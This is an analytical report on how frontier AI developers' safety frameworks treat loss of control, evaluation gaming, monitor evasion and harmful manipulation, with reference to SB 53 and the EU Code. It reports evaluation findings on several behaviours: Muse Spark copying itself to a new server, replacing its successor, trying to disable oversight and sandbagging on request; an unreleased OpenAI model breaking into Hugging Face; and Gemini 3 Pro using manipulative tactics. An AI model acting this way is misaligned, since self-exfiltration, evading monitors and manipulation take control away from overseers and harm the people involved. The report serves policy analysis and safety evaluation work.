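The approach depends on Meta's assumption, stated in a footnote, that catastrophic harm will eventually follow if an AI system stops performing as intended. This is a strong claim, since software often malfunctions without causing a catastrophe. It is more reasonable for the systems in Meta's definition, which have a large real-world impact and can't be brought back under human control.

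A control-based definition is also useful under SB 53, whose item on evading control applies only above a minimum level of harm. The definition lets Meta treat a disabled monitor as dangerous without first predicting a number of casualties. But its coverage depends on Meta's list of control mechanisms, which is incomplete.

### How a model reaches a threshold

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first is a "capability checkpoint" of fairly simple tasks, and a model that passes any part of it moves on to harder tests.

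| | Checkpoint | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI R&D | Consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | Does the work of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or substantially accelerates AI progress |
| Gaming evaluations | Performs very differently on chosen tests when the test is designed to elicit this | Recognises tests, adapts to look compliant and consistently escapes detection |
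| Evading monitors | Does a hidden side task with little loss of performance on its main task | Identifies the monitoring system and consistently evades or disables it undetected |

Meta gives a measurable example of accelerating progress. Within 18 months, models would have to reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and science, each time within six months of the benchmark's release.

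For the last two rows, Meta also counts a model as having the harder ability if the company can't rule it out with reasonable confidence. If a model does well on the harder tests, Meta does more threat modelling and writes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) to decide whether the risk is "high" or "critical".

Meta also changed what "high" and "critical" mean in every domain. In 2025, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now a model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one, meaning it would be a material factor. It is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

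More models should therefore reach a threshold, but the consequences of reaching one are milder. Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with mitigations" at the critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. The change is smaller than it looks, because Meta could already lower a model's risk with safeguards and then proceed. But the old version also required a pause while the company investigated, and restricted access to a critical model to a small number of experts. Version 2 lets development continue if Meta itself judges that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

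### The threat models Meta put off

In a section on "emerging" outcomes, Meta identified two more control mechanisms whose failure could be catastrophic, but it considers existing tests for them too immature to use in decisions.

As an organisation relies more on AI, its staff may become less able to oversee it, either because they lose the skills to check its work or because the work becomes too difficult for them to check. Meta notes that this can happen gradually across society, until people can no longer intervene effectively when a system malfunctions.

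The other is containment. A model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems, acquire money or computing power, or replicate itself. This is the plainest example of a model evading its developer under SB 53, and the Code's definition also mentions self-replication. Meta's existing tests would catch part of this risk, because a model that copies itself usually has to get past a monitor first, but they would miss a model that escaped through an unmonitored system.

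A third emerging risk is physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of commercial drones to injure people. Under one possible test Meta describes, a model that can't land a simulated drone on a particular piece of furniture would be ruled out as a danger. Meta has not yet set a threshold.

### Fraud and extortion

Few frameworks have anything comparable to SB 53's list of crimes by an unsupervised model. Meta's closest match is an outcome called Cyber 3, which it revised in version 2 to describe large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In the threat scenario, AI automates much of a scam business, including choosing victims, winning their trust over time and moving the money, at far lower cost than is possible without frontier AI.

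Meta's Cyber 3 scenario covers fraud and extortion better than SB 53 does in some respects. It applies even if a person is running the scheme, it has no $1 billion minimum, and it counts losses across thousands of victims without anyone having to decide whether they were a single incident. But Cyber 3 is about scams at scale, so an agent that talked one company's finance staff into transferring $1 billion would fit SB 53 more clearly.

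Theft by hacking falls under Meta's other two cyber outcomes. Meta also broadened one of these, which previously required a model to automate a whole attack on a network with the best available security. It now requires only that the model contribute substantially to an attack on a network with typical security, so it could cover a criminal directing the model step by step. Murder and assault would mostly fall under physical autonomy, which has no threshold.

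Meta has not published a numerical threshold for Cyber 3. It plans to identify which bottlenecks hold scammers back and then test whether a model removes them. For its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, Meta hired Charlemagne Labs to analyse the economics of such scams. Charlemagne Labs found that AI could help scammers most with tasks such as automated hacking and reconnaissance, rather than with social engineering.

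Charlemagne Labs also tested social engineering directly in 852 scenarios. Muse Spark tried to get a second AI model, instructed to be sceptical, to take actions such as clicking a link or installing software. The second model, a version of Google's Gemini, also judged how believable and consistent Muse Spark was and how long it kept up the pretence. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, compared with 54.0 for Kimi K2.5, the best of four openly available models. The comparison is rough because a length limit cut off half of Kimi's responses. Meta concluded from the economic analysis that such a small advantage wouldn't make catastrophic fraud possible.

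### The risks that remain outside

Meta kept its four criteria for including a risk, which closely resemble OpenAI's, but it changed the one requiring a risk to be "net new". In 2025, Meta compared the risk with what was possible using existing tools and resources. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from those tools, so a risk can still count as net new when a competitor's model is equally dangerous. SB 53 has a similar rule about publicly available information. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models, so its tests may not use the new baseline.

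Meta doesn't publish a verdict on each criterion. The table is one way of applying them.

| Risk | Plausible, with a scenario Meta can simulate | Catastrophic | Net new | Immediate or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes for failed testing and monitoring, not yet for escape | By assumption | Yes | Yes, by definition |
| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful, because materials are the main obstacle | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
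| Radiological weapons | Probably | Doubtful in deaths, possible in economic damage | Doubtful | Probably |
| Harmful manipulation | Partly, since persuasion is testable but its path to catastrophe is long | Possibly | Yes, in scale and cost | Usually not |

Meta has added nuclear and radiological weapons, which its framework previously omitted, to its emerging list. It argues that access to materials limits nuclear risk much more than access to expert knowledge does. Like OpenAI, Meta makes no separate argument for radiological weapons, even though some radioactive sources are far easier to obtain than weapons-grade uranium. Meta says it will keep consulting experts on whether and how to test for both.

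Meta doesn't include manipulation even on its list of emerging risks. Its most relevant statement is that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that other safety and integrity processes deal with these. Meta doesn't name manipulation there, but a slow campaign to change public opinion fits the description well.

That answer is more persuasive from Meta than from most developers, because Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and can remove influence operations where many of them spread. But removing them there doesn't stop campaigns on platforms Meta doesn't own, and it doesn't commit Meta to measuring how manipulative a model is before releasing it.

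Meta is also less strict about gradual harm elsewhere in version 2. Its emerging list includes the slow erosion of human oversight, presumably because this could become irreversible. People who have been manipulated may not want to reverse the result either, which was Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's use of the same criterion. Meta could also define manipulation the way it defines loss of control, by asking whether a model can defeat the systems that detect coordinated campaigns, so that it wouldn't have to predict which election would go wrong.

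Meta's omission of manipulation has no consequence under the state laws. Meta refused to sign Europe's Code, but the AI Act may still require it to explain how its other processes deal with that risk.

### What Meta found in its own models

Before safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. After adding refusals and monitoring, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It rated cybersecurity and loss of control moderate or lower from the start.

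The table shows some of the loss-of-control results. The reference levels for honesty and harmful actions come from the framework, and Meta gave the others in the report.

| Test | Muse Spark | Meta's reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take a person over an hour | 42.9% | About 50% would suggest the engineering skill needed to automate AI R&D |
| Winning any medal in machine-learning competitions | 15.8% | 60% would suggest the same |
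| Completing a main task and a hidden side task, unmonitored | 36.2% | Over 60% would be a significant covert ability |
| The same, with a monitor | 8.8% | Over 60% would be a substantial ability to evade monitoring |
| Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | At least 40% |
| Harmful actions as an agent whose goals or survival are at stake | 47.7% | At most 50% |

Muse Spark's success rate on its main task fell from 81.7% to 49.2% when it also had a hidden task, often because it finished the hidden task and abandoned the main one. It could deliberately underperform when told to, which looks close to Meta's checkpoint for gaming evaluations, but a simple monitor caught this more than 90% of the time.

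The result for harmful actions was much closer to the limit, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0% on the same test. Meta noted that Muse Spark would not be able to act as an agent inside its Meta AI assistant. It also said that it considers the report's reference levels when judging a model's risk, but that they don't automatically determine the risk rating. They are therefore weaker than the measurable tiers in the EU Code, which have stated consequences when crossed.

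Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, obtained the most worrying results. In its scenarios, Muse Spark learned that its goal conflicted with its developers' goals and that they would replace it. When strongly instructed to achieve its goal, it "often copied itself to the new server" and replaced its successor. It also tried to disable oversight at significant rates. Meta reported both findings, but treated the copying as an emerging outcome that could not directly inform its risk rating.

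Meta's caution is reasonable, because the scenarios were artificial and had no realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously observed, which makes its behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Even so, Meta had strong evidence that its model would try to escape under some conditions, and its framework had no threshold that covered this.

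The reports that followed used the same three domains. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents to reason for longer, and Meta gave it the same risk ratings. By Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 9, 2026), Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards. The model's success rate on one set of hacking challenges had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%.

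Meta still rated loss of control moderate or lower for Muse Spark 1.1, although the evidence was mixed. Harmful actions in the agent test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, while the model's score for working out and overcoming constraints in its environment rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Meta also gave outside developers access to the model through an API, with tools for building agents. The July report has no section on emerging outcomes, where Meta had described the self-copying test in April.

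Meta released another model, Muse Spark 1.3, on September 2, and Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) refers to a Meta evaluation report for it. Meta was still applying version 2 of the framework in July, and it is unclear whether the company revised it later in the year. Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so a new version should appear by April 2027.

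### Law, new models or a new strategy?

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta gave a technological explanation for the addition and didn't mention any law. It said that as models advance, it was evaluating how they behave with more autonomy and whether the controls on them work.

The timing supports this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems before launching Muse Spark, and Meta published the new framework on the same day as the model. By Meta's assessment, Muse Spark was not capable enough to explain why Meta added the new domain, but Meta was planning for more autonomous products. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, linked the September update to future personal agents.

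Meta had also changed how it released models. Its earlier Llama family had openly available weights, while Muse Spark was closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot in strategy. A developer can monitor a closed model in operation, so it can plan for losing that ability. This helps explain the form of the second outcome. The switch to a closed model explains less about why Meta added the domain. Meta says loss of control is about equally likely with any kind of deployment, and it returned to open weights for a smaller model in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

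The wording of version 2 is the best evidence that law mattered. Several passages in Meta's framework closely follow SB 53:

- It covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ "integer or floating point operations", including later fine-tuning.
- Meta will give authorities summaries of the risks from using models internally, "as appropriate".
- Employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk.
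- The drone scenario involves "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the statute's exact phrase.

Meta's definition of loss of control also contains the same three verbs as the European Code's, "direct", "modify" and "shut down". Its rule for updating the framework is very close to the Code's as well. Meta's rule applies when someone has reason to think that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been materially undermined.

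This makes it very likely that Meta wrote version 2 with both texts in mind, even though it had rejected the Code. But Meta might have included loss of control without them. If it had only been trying to meet a deadline, it would probably have acted before SB 53 took effect on January 1, and it would have had little need to design such detailed tests. The law probably explains much of the document's structure and vocabulary, but the move towards autonomous agents also gave Meta its own reason to take the risk seriously.

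## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon changed by the end of 2026

Meta added loss of control to its framework without signing the EU Code. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the Code's safety and security chapter, and so agreed to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as CBRN and cyber offence. Their published frameworks reflect that agreement unevenly. Microsoft's list of risk domains now includes all four, while Amazon's appears not to have changed since February 2025.

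### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

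OpenAI had probably not replaced version 2 of its framework by December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that Astra met the framework's Critical cyber threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses version 2's three Tracked Categories. A new version could have kept the same categories, but OpenAI would presumably have announced it.

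Version 2 gave OpenAI little guidance for a model at the Critical level. It requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had not done so before Astra approached that level. According to Axios, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many Astra and cyber research projects remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

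The reported reasons for the rewrite concern dangerous cyber capabilities and models that escape, not persuasion. OpenAI had not restored persuasion as a Tracked Category by November. It was still using its rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) and its investigations of misuse, the measures it had named when it removed the category. It updated the Model Spec on October 29, three weeks after publishing a post on disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations.

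### How OpenAI covers loss of control

OpenAI's voluntary policy covers loss of control mainly through its threshold for self-improvement, and it leaves replication and the undermining of safeguards as Research Categories. The compliance framework of May 2026 goes further. OpenAI defines loss of control there by combining the Code's wording with two items from SB 53, evading the control of a developer or user and committing serious crimes autonomously. It then describes three tiers:

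| Tier | Skill and independence | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at the level of a human expert | Deceives people only in narrow scenarios that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert doing complex, sustained work | Reliably evades detection by various tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

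As written, the tiers appear to require both the skill and the deception, so a model that was very good at hiding from monitors but mediocre at long projects might stay below Tier 2. OpenAI considers the tiers settled only for self-improvement, yet none of them mentions AI research. The Preparedness Framework sets how good at AI research a model must be to trigger safeguards.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer applies safeguards only to models it judges dangerous, a model it underestimates will not get them.

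OpenAI now bases some monitoring on a model's general ability. According to Constantin, the new system runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word), and OpenAI wants it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and since August 7 has also used it whenever Astra works with tools. An alert within 30 minutes would have come very early in the Hugging Face attack, which went on for days, provided the classifiers detected the attack.

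This monitoring may be OpenAI's most useful protection against loss of control, but the company introduced it after publishing version 2 and the compliance framework. Neither text, as originally published, commits OpenAI to keeping it.

### OpenAI's legal position

OpenAI designates its compliance framework as both its "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the Code requires. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

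The designation matters in California because OpenAI makes more specific promises in the Preparedness Framework, such as misalignment protections before large-scale internal use, than in the compliance framework, where it promises "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model and how people will use it. OpenAI had not yet published the compliance framework when a watchdog group accused it in February 2026 of breaking its safety commitments. A similar accusation would now be harder to make under a developer's duty to follow its own framework.

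California's Attorney General could reply that OpenAI has made at least an appendix of the Preparedness Framework part of its legal framework. OpenAI writes in the compliance framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to that appendix for details of how it makes deployment decisions.

The compliance framework still differs from the two sets of rules in several ways:

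- **Harmful manipulation:** OpenAI still sets no tiers. Any fuller version that it sent to the AI Office probably has no finished ones either, because OpenAI says it is "in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, and it doesn't include manipulation among the risks whose severity and probability it estimates.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons:** Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI promises more research on the others.
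- **Crimes by an unsupervised model:** OpenAI names the crimes on SB 53's list, but its tiers don't measure most of the abilities they would require, such as skill at fraud.
- **Internal use:** OpenAI's process covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, with respect to the risk that they get around oversight. It doesn't specify which cases. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

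Because of Astra, OpenAI also needs a fourth cyber tier to comply with the Code, even though it tests cyber capability extensively. The Code requires a tier that a signatory's models have not reached. Astra has reached the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which describes the same ability as the top cyber tier in the compliance framework. SB 53 does not require an unreached tier.

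OpenAI has promised to reassess the compliance framework at least once every twelve months from the dates SB 53 and the Code took effect. The first deadline for SB 53 is January 1, 2027. OpenAI must publish material changes, so outsiders should be able to see whether it adds a tier.

### Google DeepMind's treatment of misalignment

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025, and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest on the company's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026 and probably remained in force in December.

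Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation as a risk domain, along with more material on models that resist human control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes such resistance as the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. The material on resistance expanded an existing domain, since Google DeepMind had already set levels for deceptive alignment in February 2025.

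Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was expanding its risk domains as part of an "evidence-based approach to staying ahead of emerging risks", and mentioned continuing work with outside experts. Recent models had schemed and deceived people in tests, so there was some evidence of such risks. The Code probably also influenced the choice, since Google had signed it less than two months earlier and Google DeepMind used the Code's term, "harmful manipulation", to name the new domain.

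Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment, but less firmly than most other domains. Google DeepMind tries to detect when a model reaches levels of "instrumental reasoning" ability at which it could undermine human control without further safeguards. But it calls these levels exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and it doesn't link them to explicit criteria for accepting a risk. In most other domains, the capability levels help define whether a risk is acceptable. If a model reached a misalignment level, Google DeepMind would have reason to worry, but the framework would give it no rule for deciding whether to release the model.

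Levels that are only illustrative don't meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, though there is a reasonable case for this caution. Relying on a poor measurement could lead a developer to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and researchers don't agree on how much reasoning ability a model needs before it can defeat oversight. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework partly because of similar doubts about its tests. Google DeepMind at least kept misalignment in its framework, where outsiders can follow progress on it.

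Google DeepMind merged the misalignment domain with the one for machine learning R&D in version 3.1 of its framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the Frontier Risk newsletter. The company also introduced "tracked capability levels" and raised its security standard for misuse risks. The new standard starts from RAND's Security Level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

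Merging misalignment with machine learning R&D could strengthen or weaken Google DeepMind's coverage of loss of control. Coverage would be stronger if the company now applies its firmer rules for machine learning R&D to misalignment. It makes sense to consider the two risks together, because a model that can do advanced AI research inside the company also has unusually good opportunities to sabotage its successors. But if a model must be good at AI research before Google DeepMind examines it for misalignment, the framework could miss one that is better at evading oversight than at research, as Anthropic's policy could in 2025.

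According to the commentary, version 3.1 is an improvement overall, but its new governance section is thin and Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The governance section matters because the Code and SB 53 both require developers to explain who is responsible for managing risk, and version 3.0 no longer named the company's safety councils.

Google DeepMind's remaining gap with SB 53 is smaller. Its framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and at least some forms of evading control. The framework does not separately list theft, extortion or violence by an unsupervised model, so the company would have to show that its cyber and misalignment domains cover those risks. It could probably show this for theft by hacking, but less easily for fraud.

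### xAI's three rewrites

xAI replaced its draft of February 2025 with a final Risk Management Framework on August 20, 2025, less than three weeks after announcing that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. In that document, xAI (2025) kept the draft's two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. It described "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" to manage them. The word "may" is important under a law like SB 53, which penalises a company for not following its framework, because it is hard to break a promise that one may do something.

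The next version is dated December 31, 2025, one day before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and said it "complies with" the California law. The new name is close to the statute's term, "frontier AI framework", which Counsel Stack's copy of the law defines as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". xAI kept its two categories and said they include, but are not limited to, catastrophic risk as California defines it.

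Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, xAI turned its existing framework into its compliance document, so it has no second document with stronger promises outside the legal framework. But xAI has a reason to keep all its commitments modest, because California can enforce every one of them.

A framework may not comply with the law even if its developer says it does. The phrase "includes, but is not limited to" adds every item in California's definition to xAI's categories but sets no threshold for any of them. That may be enough to comply with SB 53 under the legislative committee's lenient reading, but New York's law will require more detail.

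xAI (2026) revised the framework again on June 30, 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. It now borrows terms from the Code's safety chapter and sorts the model behaviour it tests into three groups:

| Group | xAI's example | Closest of the Code's four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse potential | The model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards | Any risk that depends on misuse |
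| Concerning propensities | The model tends to deceive its user | Loss of control |
| Dual-use capabilities | The model has offensive cyber skills | Cyber offence and CBRN |

The third column is an interpretation, because the Code starts from harms, while xAI starts from how a model behaves. The "dual-use capabilities" group brings xAI closer to the Code, which requires tiers based on what a model can do. The other two groups cover the numbers on refusing dangerous questions and on dishonesty that reviewers criticised in 2025.

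Manipulation fits poorly into this arrangement because the Code covers people who use a model to deceive others, as well as a model's own tendency to deceive users. xAI had no manipulation domain in August 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since set a tier for one. xAI would find it hard to justify leaving manipulation out, because the risk is in the one chapter of the Code it signed.

The dates suggest that xAI revised its framework because of legal deadlines. It published each of the three versions shortly after agreeing to a set of rules or shortly before authorities could enforce one. That may explain why the December changes were mostly to the name, scope and statement of compliance, while the two risk categories stayed the same.

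### Microsoft's two new domains

Microsoft made the simplest change. The first version of its Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, had an appendix with capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. In the February 2026 edition, Microsoft kept all three and added loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Microsoft most likely added these two risks because it had signed the Code in the meantime. They are exactly the two specified risks that the first version of its framework lacked, and Microsoft uses the Code's names for them. It also added a section on how it identifies the high-risk capabilities it tracks. Stelling and colleagues had found that the first version explained its choice of risks poorly, and the Code requires signatories to have a process for identifying risks.

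Microsoft's framework now covers loss of control as a separate domain from advanced autonomy. This addresses a weakness, because advanced autonomy measured what a model could do unaided and not whether it would resist correction. A model can be highly autonomous but easy to shut down, or it can resist control without being able to do several days of useful work.

Microsoft's new thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation are evidently short. The two domains share a single page of the appendix in the February 2026 edition, while CBRN weapons, cyber operations and advanced autonomy each start on a new page. This suggests that Microsoft, like every other developer that has tried to define the two newer domains, had less to say about them. A brief threshold can still be measurable, so the length doesn't show that these thresholds fail to meet the Code.

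Microsoft has closed its main gap under California's SB 53, because the law covers evading control but not manipulation. Microsoft's framework manages risks to national security and "at-scale public safety", which is broad enough to include mass-casualty crimes by an unsupervised agent. But none of its five domains is specifically about fraud or extortion.

Microsoft did all this in its existing framework rather than in a separate compliance document. The same thresholds therefore apply to its legal duties and its own release decisions, and there is less doubt about which text California could enforce. The disadvantage, as with xAI, is that a company may promise less when its whole framework is legally binding.

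### Amazon's unchanged list

Amazon's framework still has its original three domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI R&D. Amazon does not appear to have published a newer edition or a separate compliance framework by the end of 2026.

Amazon's choice of domains affected how it tested Nova Premier, then its most capable multimodal model, which processes images and video as well as text. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), from Amazon's responsible AI team, used automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies to find out whether the model exceeded the company's thresholds for release. They described this as the first comprehensive evaluation of the model's critical risks under Amazon's framework. The evaluation targeted the framework's three domains, which did not include manipulation or loss of control.

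That evaluation came out in July 2025, shortly before the EU duties began. Amazon then signed the Code but continued to rely on the same framework. In October 2025, it answered the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary questionnaire about companies' AI safety practices. Its answer on evaluation referred readers to the part of its framework on testing for critical capabilities.

Amazon says its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* focuses on severe risks that are "unique to frontier AI models" as they grow and that need specialised tests and safeguards. It leaves other risks to its wider, eight-part responsible AI programme. A company that hadn't signed the Code might use this to justify omitting manipulation, but Amazon signed it and so accepted that manipulation is a systemic risk. This focus also doesn't explain why the framework omits loss of control, a risk that grows with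 a model's abilities and needs specialised tests.

Amazon's AI R&D threshold covers part of the loss of control risk, because the Code's definition of that risk mentions models that create or improve other AI systems. The threshold doesn't cover a model that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown but can't do AI research. Amazon may have sent the AI Office a fuller, unpublished framework that covers all four risks.

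An unpublished framework would help Amazon much less in California. But SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above its computing threshold. If Amazon has, it must publish a framework that addresses loss of control. If it hasn't, it has no duty under SB 53, and its omissions matter only in Europe. SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but not to change them.

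Microsoft added both domains without writing a second document or giving up its original thresholds. Amazon sells similar services and accepted the same commitments, so the difficulty of the subject alone doesn't explain its silence. Amazon may have been under less pressure to respond. The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the Code didn't cover either company, and most of the public dispute over safety commitments has been about developers with better-known chatbots.

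### Sorting the responses

The table sorts what each company did about gaps in its framework after March 2025. A company can appear in more than one column.

| Developer | Added a domain | Wrote a second document | Justified an omission in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss of control and manipulation, only in the compliance framework | Yes, in May 2026 | Yes, for nuclear weapons and manipulation tiers |
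| Google DeepMind | Manipulation, in September 2025 | Not known | Partly: it calls its misalignment levels exploratory |
| xAI | None in 2025 | No, it made its existing framework the compliance document | Not known |
| Microsoft | Loss of control and manipulation, by February 2026 | Not known | It omits none of the Code's four risks |
| Amazon | None known | Not known | Only a general statement about scope |

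Of the five companies, only Amazon appears to have said nothing publicly about the domains missing from its framework. OpenAI said the most, and its explanations make its gaps easier to find than Microsoft's or xAI's. For example, it admits that it has no settled way to assess manipulation. A regulator that looked only for admitted gaps would therefore treat OpenAI more harshly than a company that added a heading with a vague threshold, or added nothing.

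## Testing for harmful manipulation, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and METR left the manipulation tier in its sample framework blank. Google DeepMind set a threshold and tested a model against it with human participants, and researchers mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute pitted AI models against champion debaters. These experiments show that a developer can measure how persuasive its model is, but they don't establish how persuasive a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

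### Why a persuasive model isn't necessarily a dangerous one

To assess this risk, a developer has to find out three things. The first is the model's persuasive effect, or how far it changes what people believe or do. Measuring this requires human participants and a comparison group, because ordinary material such as a leaflet can also change people's minds. The second is the model's tendency to manipulate, or how often it uses tactics that bypass a person's judgement, such as guilt or invented urgency. Testers can count these tactics in transcripts. The third is harm at scale, such as a distorted election, which a developer can only estimate before release.

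The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so the relevant harm is harm at scale. That harm depends on how persuasive the model is, how many people it reaches, how long the effect lasts, whether anyone is arguing the other side, and whether the new belief does any damage. Researchers usually hold all but the first of these constant in an experiment. They pay people to listen, leave out opposing arguments and ask for opinions straight afterwards. A large effect in an experiment could therefore make little difference in an election, and even a small effect could matter a great deal if the model talks to tens of millions of people.

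### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. A model reaches it if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" (quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework has the same wording.

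Because the threshold refers to interactions, it would seem to exclude a model that wrote thousands of propaganda posts for someone else to publish. The Code's definition might still cover such a model, since it stresses conversations but doesn't appear to require them. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote to version 3.1 that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's persuasive model doesn't make the threshold harder to reach. But the company may take rival models into account later, when it decides whether a release would add much risk.

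Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "substantially" in the threshold or name the high-stakes contexts. It labels the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and says the threshold may change significantly.

The label matters less for manipulation than it did for misalignment, because Google DeepMind classed manipulation as a form of misuse in version 3.0 and its ordinary misuse rules apply. If a model reached the threshold, the company would need safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before releasing it. Unlike OpenAI's paragraph on manipulation, the threshold can therefore block a release. But it includes no number, so it is doubtful that it counts as a measurable tier under the Code.

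### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

When the threshold came out, a Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants. Google DeepMind published the first results in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro.

The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the company recorded whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

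Google DeepMind reported the results as odds ratios. If one in five flashcard readers changed sides (odds of 1 to 4) and one in three chatbot users did (odds of 1 to 2), the odds ratio would be 2. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, and did not differ significantly from each other. Neither model came near the "alert threshold", which the company sets slightly below the actual threshold as an early warning, so the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the actual threshold.

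That conclusion is hard to check because the report's text doesn't include how large an effect would have triggered the alert. A study of this size could also miss a modest difference between two models.

In the test of tendencies, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective. It based its assessment mainly on the effect on participants because the threshold concerns misuse.

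### Nine studies in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) extended the test of Gemini 3 Pro to 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The lead authors work at Google DeepMind, so this is a developer's study of its own model, although they published their test materials.

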